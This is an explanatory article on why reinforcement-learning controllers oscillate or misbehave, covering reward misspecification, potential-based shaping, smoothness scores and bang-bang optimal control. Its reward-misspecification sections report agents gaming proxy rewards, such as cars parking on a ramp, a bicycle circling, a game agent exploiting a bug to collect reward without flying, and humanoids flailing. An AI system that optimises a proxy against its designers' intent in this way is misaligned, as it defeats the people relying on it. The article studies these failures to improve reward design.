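# Oscillation and other undesirable behaviour in reinforcement-learning controllers: reward misspecification, smoothness penalties and policy regularisation

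## How a learned controller is trained, and what counts as oscillation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Applied to a machine, it produces a controller, a function that reads, for example, a drone's rotation sensors and outputs motor commands many times a second. Engineers use it when a controller would be hard to design and tune by hand. These controllers can score well in training and still shake. Their commands change rapidly or jump between the limits of the actuator, so that motors overheat, parts wear out and the machine may veer off course. Other learned controllers run smoothly and collect reward without doing the task the designer intended.

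Researchers explain this in three ways. Some say the reward omits something the designer wants. Others blame the learning process, which can produce an oscillating controller even when the reward is sound. A third group blames differences between the simulator and the real machine, such as delays, sensor noise and unmodelled forces, which cause oscillations that never occurred in training. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how training works.

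### The control loop and the update

A learned controller works in fixed time steps. At each step it receives an observation and computes an action, and the machine (or a simulation of it) moves to a new state. During training the controller also receives a reward, a number that grades the step. The function from observation to action is the policy, usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters, written θ. *ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) uses two driving simulators. In one, the observation consists of 259 numbers describing the vehicle and its laser range readings, and the action consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle and brake. This simulator runs at 10 steps a second (10 Hz). The other, a car-following task, runs at 50 Hz.

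A command can oscillate at no more than half this control rate, because a signal that flips at every step takes two steps to complete a cycle. Conventional control engineers prefer to run the loop several times faster than the machine can respond, which helps them separate noise from real motion. But Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found that neural networks that issue commands much faster than the machine responds seem more prone to learn non-smooth behaviour.

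Training aims at the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and at 50 Hz those 100 steps last only two seconds. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

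A policy-gradient method improves the policy in small steps. In the form that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the update is

θ ← θ + α · E[ A(s, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s) ]

where πθ(a | s) is the probability with which the policy picks a in state s, the gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes a more likely, α is the step size, and E stands for the average over the states and actions met in training. Actions that did better than average become more likely, and the rest less likely.

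Three algorithms of this family recur in work on oscillation, and the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes them from a control engineer's perspective. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects fresh data for each round of updates and clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities to prevent drastic policy changes in any one round. SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored data and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy so that it keeps exploring. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy that gives one action per state, and adjusts that action to increase the Q-value estimated by a learned critic. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its training targets, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

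The update does not compare an action with the previous one. Unless the designer adds such a comparison to the reward, or a smoothness term to the training objective, smoothness affects training only through its effect on the return.

### Noise in training, none in use

A learner has to try different actions to find out which are better, so PPO and SAC sample each training action from a bell curve whose centre the network computes, and TD3 adds random noise to its output. After training, engineers usually switch the randomness off and send the centre of the curve to the motors. The SAC example in the documentation of Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement-learning library, runs the trained policy in this deterministic mode. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) give reliability, safety and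 traceability as the practical reasons for removing the randomness. They also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the objective and the form of the noise, that an algorithm which trains with noise and then removes it converges to the best deterministic policy.

Oscillation in a deployed controller usually comes from the policy and the control loop it runs in, not from left-over exploration noise. For this reason, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure smoothness on the noise-free action in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) defines action oscillation as a trained agent choosing different actions in consecutive steps even though the states differ only slightly.

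That definition concerns the sequence of commands, not the shape of the policy. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) distinguishes a smooth mapping, in which nearby states produce nearby actions, from the oscillation that appears when the controller runs, and its benchmark examines the latter. A sharp jump in the policy causes no trouble if the machine never goes near it, but a great deal if the jump is exactly at the target.

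### Four kinds of bad behaviour

The word "oscillation" covers several faults that do different damage. One is high-frequency jitter, a rapid flicker of the command around a sensible average. The machine's body is too heavy to follow the flicker, so its path can look perfect while the actuators are under strain. Neuroflight, a learned drone controller from Boston University, shows how much extra current jitter can draw. In test flights that Mysore and colleagues report, it followed the pilot's commanded rotation rates with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second, close to the 5.01 of a PID controller. PID is the standard hand-tuned kind of controller, which computes its command from the error, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change. The learned controller drew 22.87 amperes, against 8.07 for the PID controller. Much of the extra current went into heating the motors, and flights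 became shorter.

Bang-bang control uses only the extreme values of the action, such as full throttle and full brake. If it switches at every step, it is also jitter, with the largest amplitude the actuator allows. But it can also switch slowly, and for some tasks it is the best possible control. Shamass lists bang-bang speed commands and rapid steering oscillation as causes of actuator wear and passenger discomfort. Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2022) write in *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* that sudden changes of action in a miniature racing car lower efficiency, wear out the mechanism and can make the vehicle dangerous to run.

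In slow cycling, the machine itself swings back and forth around its target. The command may change gently from step to step, so the problem may not be visible in the motor signal alone. The machine loses accuracy and uses energy speeding up and slowing down when it should be at rest. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier drone experiments by Molchanov and colleagues in which some learned controllers flew stably, while others had faults ranging from visible oscillation of the frame to an inability to take off.

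A controller can also act smoothly but track its target poorly. In a tracking test in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent without any smoothing zigzagged along a cosine-shaped path, while a heavily smoothed agent fluctuated the least but could no longer follow the path properly. On the Boston drone, one variant that was trained only to take similar actions in similar states drew just 4.59 amperes but missed the commanded rotation rate by 14.85 degrees per second on average. Such a controller puts little strain on the motors, but the hardware is still at risk if the machine goes off course.

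### A tracking problem in one dimension

Oscillation can arise even in a very simple problem. Mysore and colleagues built one without noise or complicated dynamics, in which a controller must move a position c to a goal g. The controller observes the error s = g − c, and its action a is added to the position. (The paper prints the update as s(t+1) = c(t) + a(t), which agrees with the rest of the problem if the left side is read as the new position.) With the goal held fixed, the error after the action is s − a, so the ideal policy is a = s, which removes the error in one step.

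Now suppose a policy outputs only +1 or −1, according to the sign of the error. From an error of 0.3 it outputs +1 and overshoots to −0.7, then outputs −1 and returns to 0.3, and this cycle repeats forever. The same happens from any starting error between 0 and 1. The two errors are always 1 apart on opposite sides of the target, so their average size is 0.5. If the actuator cannot move more than 1 per step, this policy is as good as any while the error is large. From 3.3, the best available action is +1 for three steps, which brings the error to 0.3. The policy goes wrong only at the next step, where it outputs +1 again instead of a smaller action.

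The trained agents learned nearly this policy. Mysore and colleagues plot the actions for TD3, which lie close to the two-valued rule and far from the straight line a = s, and they report similar responses from the other algorithms they tested. They add that oscillation learned early in training seems to act as a local optimum that the agents fail to escape. When they added their smoothness penalty to the policy's training objective, the actions moved much closer to the line.

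### Three cases, by what the reward pays

Whether the reward is responsible for such a result depends on how the two policies' returns compare under it. The comparison comes out differently for each of three simple rewards for the tracking problem. The returns below assume a starting error of 0.3, γ = 0.99, an infinite episode, and a reward computed from the error after each action.

| Reward at each step | Return of a = s | Return of the ±1 policy | Effect |
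|---|---|---|---|
| Distance gained towards the goal, with no charge for distance lost | 0.3 | 19.9 | favours oscillation |
| 1 if the error is under 1, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | indifferent |
| Minus the size of the error | 0 | −50.1 | penalises oscillation |

The first reward counts only progress. The ideal policy earns 0.3 once and then nothing, because it has no further progress to make. The two-valued policy loses 0.4 of distance without penalty, regains it on the next step for a reward of 0.4, and repeats this indefinitely. A learner that finds this oscillation has optimised the reward correctly, so only changing the objective will help. This example is the purest illustration of the view that the reward is incomplete.

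Under the second reward, errors of 0.3, −0.7 and zero all earn the maximum. The update therefore does not push the policy towards any one of them, and the outcome depends on the network's initial parameters and on chance during exploration. The first two views both apply here, because the reward does not specify smoothness and the learning process determines it instead, often badly.

Shamass argues that this kind of indifference is inherent in vehicle control. A car's inertia averages out rapid changes in the command, so jittery and smooth steering with the same average lead to nearly the same next states, and the critic's Q estimates for the two are nearly equal. His measurements fit the argument fairly well. A separate network that imitated smoothed versions of a SAC driver's actions cut steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21, with no significant difference in how often the car arrived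 or crashed. Its return was about 6% lower, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A reward that strongly favoured jitter would have produced a larger loss, though a loss of this size could still reflect a weak preference for jitter or imperfect imitation.

Under the third reward the oscillating policy is plainly worse, so if a controller still oscillates, there must be another explanation. One possibility is that learning got stuck. Suppose the policy multiplies the error by a gain k and the actuator limits the result to ±1. With k = 10, the output is +1 for an error of 0.3 and −1 for an error of −0.7, and both outputs are the same with k = 9. Neither changes until the gain falls below about 3.3. The local slope is therefore zero, and a method that relies on it has no reason to lower the gain, even though a much better policy exists.

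The other possibility is that the policy works in the simulator but not on the real machine. If each command takes effect one step late, the policy a = s, which is perfect without the delay, produces the errors 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.3, 0 and repeats this six-step cycle indefinitely. More training in the simulator would not reveal the fault, because the simulator has no delay.

To find the cause of oscillation, one can score the trained policy and a smooth alternative under the training reward, in the training simulator. If the oscillating policy scores higher, the reward favours oscillation. If it scores lower and also oscillates in the simulator, the likely cause is a failure of learning. If it scores lower but oscillates only on the machine, the likely cause is a difference between the simulated and real control loops. In the one-dimensional problem, the agents oscillated in the same noiseless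 environment in which they had trained, which rules out the last cause. Choosing between the other two would require the reward, which Mysore and colleagues do not state in the paper. Their remark about a local optimum suggests that they consider the oscillation worse than the ideal behaviour under their reward, and so a failure of learning.

Neuroflight's reward penalised large changes between consecutive motor commands. Mysore and colleagues write that this reward gave smooth control in simulation, but that high-frequency oscillation appeared in real flight, where only one of dozens of trained agents proved controllable. At first, this looks like a clear example of a machine that differs from its simulator, but checking that account requires a measure of smoothness that applies to both.

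### A score for smoothness

The measure that much of the later work adopted comes from Mysore and colleagues. Earlier work had looked for outlying peaks in the frequency spectrum of the control signal. Neural networks often produce no clear peak and instead spread their activity across many frequencies, so the score adds up the whole spectrum and gives more weight to higher frequencies:

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) · Σ M_i f_i

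Here f_s is the sampling rate, n is the number of frequency components, f_i is the frequency of component i and M_i is its amplitude. The highest frequency that sampling can resolve is f_s / 2, so the factor 2 / f_s rescales every frequency to between 0 and 1. Lower scores mean smoother commands.

Take ten seconds of a command sampled at 100 Hz. That gives 1,000 samples and, leaving out the constant part, n = 500 components spaced 0.1 Hz apart. A controller that alternates between +1 and −1 at every step has all its activity at 50 Hz, with amplitude 1, so

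Sm = 2 / (500 × 100) × 1 × 50 = 0.002.

A 5 Hz sine wave of the same amplitude scores 0.0002, a tenth as much. A 50 Hz oscillation of amplitude 0.1 also scores 0.0002, so the score alone cannot be used to tell a small, fast oscillation from a large, slow one. A constant command scores zero, whether or not it is correct.

Published tables usually multiply the score by 1,000, which turns the first result into 2 and the other two into 0.2. On a standard task where the controller must swing up a pendulum and balance it, Mysore and colleagues measured 43.9 for TD3 and 9.32 for SAC. PPO scored 9.29, almost the same as SAC, but its average return was −669 against SAC's −140, so its low score did not come with good control. The researchers caution that scores from different problems cannot be compared directly.

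The comparison is more useful within a single problem. In the Neuroflight case, the learned controller scored 4.3 on the real drone and the PID controller scored 0.4. In simulation they scored 3.23 and 0.29. The learned controller was about eleven times as rough as the PID controller in both settings. Both scores were somewhat higher on the real drone, but most of the roughness was already present in simulation, so a mismatch between the simulator and the drone cannot have caused most of it.

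## How an incomplete reward makes bad control score well

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They acknowledged that their reward function rewarded this circling. The progress-only reward in the tracking problem rewards oscillation in the same way.

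The sums are easy to check on a smaller problem. An agent starts two steps from a goal. Each step closer earns 1, each step away earns 0, and reaching the goal earns 10 more and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.99 × (1 + 10) ≈ 11.9.

An agent that steps from distance 2 to distance 1, back to 2, and so on forever earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

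The cycle earns more than four times as much as the direct route, so a perfect learner would never reach the goal. A goal reward above about 49 would reverse the ranking, but at γ = 0.999 it would have to exceed about 499. Lowering γ to 0.9 also reverses the ranking, since the cycle is then worth only 5.3 and the direct route 10.9. Whether this reward describes the task therefore depends on γ, which many engineers treat as a detail of the learning algorithm.

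### Rewarding progress without paying for circles

Extra reward that guides a learner goes by the name of shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which kinds of shaping are safe. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

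Their theorem holds that the best policies under the new reward are exactly the best policies under the old one. The reason is visible when one adds up the extra reward over T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is zero at the goal, the first term on the right vanishes when the agent arrives. It also vanishes for an agent that never arrives, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero while the potential stays bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that the same shift applies to the value of every policy. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

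For the two-step problem, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. The step from 2 to 1 then earns an extra 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the step back costs 0.98. The returns from distance 2 become:

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | Plus 1 per step closer | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Cycle between 2 and 1 | 0 | 50.3 | 2.0 |
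| Stand still at 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Potential-based shaping adds 2.0 to every row, so the cycle no longer has any advantage over standing still. The agent still gets an immediate signal when it moves the right way. The obvious fix, subtracting 1 for each step away, comes close to the same result but leaves the cycle with a return of 0.5, because the discount makes each loss count slightly less than the gain before it.

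Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any addition that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason why the potential form is harmless. A learner with this shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values include the potential.

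*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that engineers in robotics mostly use direct shaping terms, which carry no such guarantee. In its tests on a running humanoid, the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally, but its shaping terms were less sensitive to scaling.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves which policies are best under the original reward, even if that reward is mistaken. If two controllers reach the goal in the same number of steps, one with steady commands and one with commands that flicker between extremes, each receives 9.9 from the goal reward and 2.0 from shaping, so they tie. No choice of potential can break the tie, even if the state includes the previous command, because the shaping total still depends only on the starting state. A penalty on changes of command can break it, but only because such a penalty is not potential-based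 and so can change which policy is best. Time limits also need care, because if one ends an episode away from the goal, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total and the agent gains by being in a high-potential state at that moment. The theorem concerns only which policy is best, so it does not guarantee that a learner will find that policy or that a real machine will behave like its simulator.

### Errors of weight, concept and scope

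Shaping goes wrong when the added reward distorts a sound objective. In many applications, the objective is itself a proxy, because the designer cannot measure or easily optimise the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, public-health policy during COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents by the true reward.

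"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts errors in the proxy reward into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration. In an ontological error, the proxy uses the wrong concept, such as rewarding high average speed instead of short journeys. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

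Pan and colleagues' main experiment varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at some network size, where the kind of behaviour also changed.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward falls | Sudden shift |
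|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration under-penalised | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes under-penalised | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health cost under-penalised | Weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
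| Riverraid | Movement under-penalised | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Shooting penalty included | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden shift comes from a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The learned policy sets the acceleration of the automated cars based on their positions and speeds, and those of the cars directly in front and behind. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed, which seems equivalent. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp so that they never merged.

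When the reward is the average speed of all cars, a car can score better by stopping on the ramp than by merging. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the tenth car stays parked and the other nine continue at 25, the average is 22.5. The passengers on the ramp never arrive, but their car adds only one zero to the ten speeds being averaged.

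This controller does not shake. A parked car has perfectly steady commands, so a smoothness penalty would make stopping more attractive still.

The Riverraid case is closer to the usual complaint about learned controllers, because its proxy does include a smoothness term, though a weak one. The agent flies a plane over a river, choosing among eighteen movement and shooting actions based on the pixels on the screen. The true reward is for staying alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly. Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the proxy and tracked both rewards. Both rose at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. Presumably the agent first learned to fly, which raised both rewards, and then survived longer by moving less smoothly.

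The paper's summary nevertheless lists this proxy as causing no fall in true reward. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but both statements can be right if the summary covers only the experiments on network size, since the fall appeared in those that varied the length of training. The summary's "no" entry for the proxy that under-penalises acceleration is open to similar doubt. For a separate test of methods that detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. The researcher labelled seven of ten policies with a misweighted reward on the merging road "problematic", and that misweighting seems to be the acceleration one. Because the labels are relative, they are only weak evidence of harm. Still, the two "no" entries, which both concern smooth motion, do not prove that a weak smoothness term is safe.

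Checking how well the proxy correlates with the true reward would usually not have caught these failures. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they tested. It was negative only for the average-speed proxy on the merging road. In the other cases it was positive, often strongly so, yet the true reward fell in several of them. The correlation was also lower for trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training, so a designer who validates a reward on early behaviour will overestimate how well it tracks the true reward. When the traffic policy could set acceleration more precisely, it earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

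A wrong proxy is not always harmful. In the other Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and so scored more. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, and they collected the survival reward without flying.

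### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Pan and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, whereas Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for errors that researchers had made unintentionally. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten had described its problem in full, so they relied mostly on writing to the authors. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Eight of those 13 were among the ten examined closely, and none of the eight set out the shaping separately from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. A penalty on lane changes can be reasonable in ordinary traffic but discourage the car from moving away from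 an erratic driver.

Knox and colleagues then compared the returns of two cars. One drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

For the two that passed, they asked how much risk the reward tolerates. The calculation looks for the success probability p at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

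G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Take a 10-kilometre trip that earns 1 per kilometre, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. A successful trip is worth 10, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked is worth 0. The equation gives p = 1/3, so under this reward a car that crashes halfway on two trips out of three scores the same on average as one that stays parked. It covers an average of 10 kilometres per crash, which equals the penalty. In this example, the penalty always equals the number of kilometres per crash at which driving breaks even, so raising that number to 100,000 would require a penalty of 100,000. If the penalty were below 5, even a trip that ended in a crash halfway would score higher than staying parked.

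A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine published rewards. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards.

These small penalties have a practical defence. An untrained car crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a penalty of 100,000, the learner may correctly find that staying still scores best, and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Even so, some faulty rewards exist because the learner could not cope with the correct one, so a mistake in the reward may be a workaround for a weakness in the learning algorithm.

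Their review treats smoothness as something a driving reward can omit. If the reward counts progress but leaves out the passengers' experience, the car may learn to drive with high acceleration and high jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Such a reward is indifferent to discomfort. To tell indifference from encouragement, they suggest taking an observed run with the bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. The same comparison distinguished the three rewards in the one-dimensional tracking problem.

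*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) quantifies this kind of comparison with a metric for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the approach to both tuning and learning rewards. The metric is only as reliable as the preferences used to compute it. For instance, a person who watches only a drone's path will have no reason to give a lower rank to a controller that overheats the motors.

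### How experts arrive at such rewards

The eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had all written a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had also used trial and error to design their latest reward.

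Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They assembled 5,196 such rewards, after removing some that were obviously wrong, and trained agents with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. They then ranked the rewards by the true score of the resulting agents, and the rankings from different training set-ups were largely uncorrelated.

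A reward can thus be overfitted to an algorithm, much as a statistical model can be overfitted to its data. It works with the settings the designer used and fails with others. This weakens the common argument that one algorithm is better than another because its controller runs smoothly while the other's oscillates under the same reward. The designer may have tuned the reward to suit the smoother algorithm.

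Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this grid world. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they chose. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from the behaviour they wanted. Many had judged each situation separately and set its reward according to how good it was. For example, being hungry but not thirsty is better than being hungry and thirsty, so it would get a higher reward. But the learner maximises the total reward, so if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink.

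Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward has the same flaw. Circling earns the most reward over time, even though rewarding riding towards the goal and giving nothing for riding away seems reasonable at any single moment. The experts made their errors in a grid world with four numbers to choose. A reward for a walking robot may contain a dozen terms, so there is little reason to expect experts to do better there by inspection alone.

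### Rewards that language models write

Some researchers now automate the trial and error with large language models, which write the reward as code and revise it based on how the trained policy performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and two new ones on simulated control tasks. The tasks come with hand-written rewards, which the researchers hid from the language models and used to judge the trained policies.

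Two of the researchers then watched recordings and rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so naturally. On the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural; the humanoids flailed their limbs. There were only two raters, and across the study they agreed less about naturalness than about completion, but on the humanoid tasks 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero.

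To rule out learning as the cause of the strange movement, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned reward comparable to that of the learned policies. Since these movements were not learned, the fault lies in what the reward measures. The test shows that a humanoid can score highly by rocking or hopping, though not that the reward ranks rocking above walking. A learner that has found such a movement therefore has little incentive to change it.

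An assistive robot in the same study had to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. Its policy scored well on the hand-written task reward but poorly on a separate reward meant to capture the patient's preferences. At one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so human or automated judges working from video would also need force readings to notice how hard the robot was pressing. Across the assistive tasks, raters' judgements of completion correlated only weakly with the benchmark score, at 0.36, compared with 0.78 for simpler robot-arm tasks.

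## When switching between extremes is the best control

A reward can describe the task correctly and still favour abrupt commands. Suppose a 1-kilogram cart stands still one metre from a target, its motor can push with up to 1 newton in either direction, and the reward is −1 for every moment until the cart is at rest on the target. The fastest plan is full thrust towards the target for one second, then full reverse thrust for the next. At half thrust, the trip takes 2.83 seconds instead of 2. If the designer cares only about speed, this reward is correct, and the best controller uses only the two extreme commands.

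Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best commands for a known system, explains when switching between extremes is best. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses the theory to explain why learned controllers so often drive their actuators to their limits.

### How the action cost shapes the best action

The argument assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly:

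ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

Here f describes how the state moves by itself and g how strongly the action pushes it. The controller maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a cost for the action. The Hamiltonian combines the immediate reward with the effect of the current motion on future reward:

H = r(s) − c(a) + pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The vector p, called the costate, measures how much future reward would rise if the state shifted slightly in each direction. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, the action on an optimal path must maximise H at every instant. Only two parts of H contain a, so the best action is the one that maximises

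w·a − c(a), where w = pᵀg(s).

The number w is the future reward gained per unit of action a. With no penalty on action, w·a is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end of the range from −1 to 1. The best action is therefore +1 whenever w is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, however small w is. If the penalty is |a|, the best action is still +1 or −1 when |w| is greater than 1, but it is 0 when |w| is less than 1. This is called bang-off-bang control. If the penalty is a², the best action is w/2, clipped to the range from −1 to 1.

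| w | No action cost | Absolute-value cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When w drifts from −0.2 to 0.2, the command jumps across its whole range in the first column but barely changes in the last. If the weight on the cost is small enough, the controller is again almost bang-bang. With a cost of 0.01a², for example, the formula gives w/0.02, so a w of 0.2 is already enough for full power.

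In *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021) obtained matching results for the discounted objective of reinforcement learning, where the slope of the value function V takes the place of p. They also showed that a designer can work in reverse, first choosing the shape of the controller, such as a curve that levels off smoothly at the actuator's limits, and then calculating the action cost that makes this shape optimal.

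Many robots fit the linear assumption because motor torques enter their equations of motion linearly. But the lift of an aircraft wing, for example, increases with its angle to the airflow only until the wing stalls, so a controller that sets the angle to maximise lift should choose an intermediate value even if the reward does not penalise the action. The derivation also leaves out randomness, although Seyde and colleagues note that similar derivations exist for systems with random disturbances.

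### How often the best controller switches

The result for linear systems dates from the 1950s. In *On the "Bang-Bang" Control Problem* (1955, published in a journal in 1956), Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross asked how to bring a damped linear system to rest as quickly as possible when no component of the control may exceed a fixed limit. Engineers had assumed intuitively that extreme values were best, and Bushaw, LaSalle and Rose had proved it in particular cases. LaSalle later extended the theory to linear systems whose properties change over time.

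The proof is geometric. The set of starting points from which the controller can reach rest grows with the time allowed, and it is convex, meaning that it has no dents. At the minimum time, the actual starting point lies on the edge of this set. A control that reaches rest from there must therefore push as far as possible in some direction, so it again maximises a linear function by setting each component to one of its limits.

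Their second theorem limits the number of switches. If a system has n state variables and its natural motions all die away without oscillating, each at a different rate, there is an optimal control in which each component changes sign at most n − 1 times. The sign of each component depends on a sum of n exponential curves, which crosses zero at most n − 1 times unless it is zero throughout.

With two state variables, one reversal is enough. Bang-bang control in this sense hardly oscillates, so the theorem cannot explain a controller that reverses its motor fifty times a second for as long as it runs.

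Endless switching can arise when w stays at zero for a period of time, which control theorists call a singular arc. H then no longer depends on the action, so the maximum principle does not determine which action to take. Suppose the action sets an object's velocity and the reward is minus the object's squared distance to a target. The best controller moves the object to the target at full speed and then outputs zero, and w is zero from that point on. A controller that can output only +1 or −1 would have to switch infinitely often in a finite time to hold the object exactly at the target, which is called chattering.

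According to Seyde and colleagues, singular arcs cannot occur if the dynamics are linear, do not change over time and allow the controller to reach any state. This is true for minimum-time problems, but the example just given meets these conditions and still has a singular arc, because its reward depends on distance instead of time. When a learned controller has to hold a target, which is a common task, a reward without action costs does not require switching, because doing nothing is at least as good.

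The error from switching depends on the time step. In the one-dimensional tracking problem, the two-valued policy had an average error of 0.5 when each command moved the position by 1. If the loop ran 100 times as fast and each command moved the position by 0.01, the average error would be 0.005, but the controller would reverse 100 times as often.

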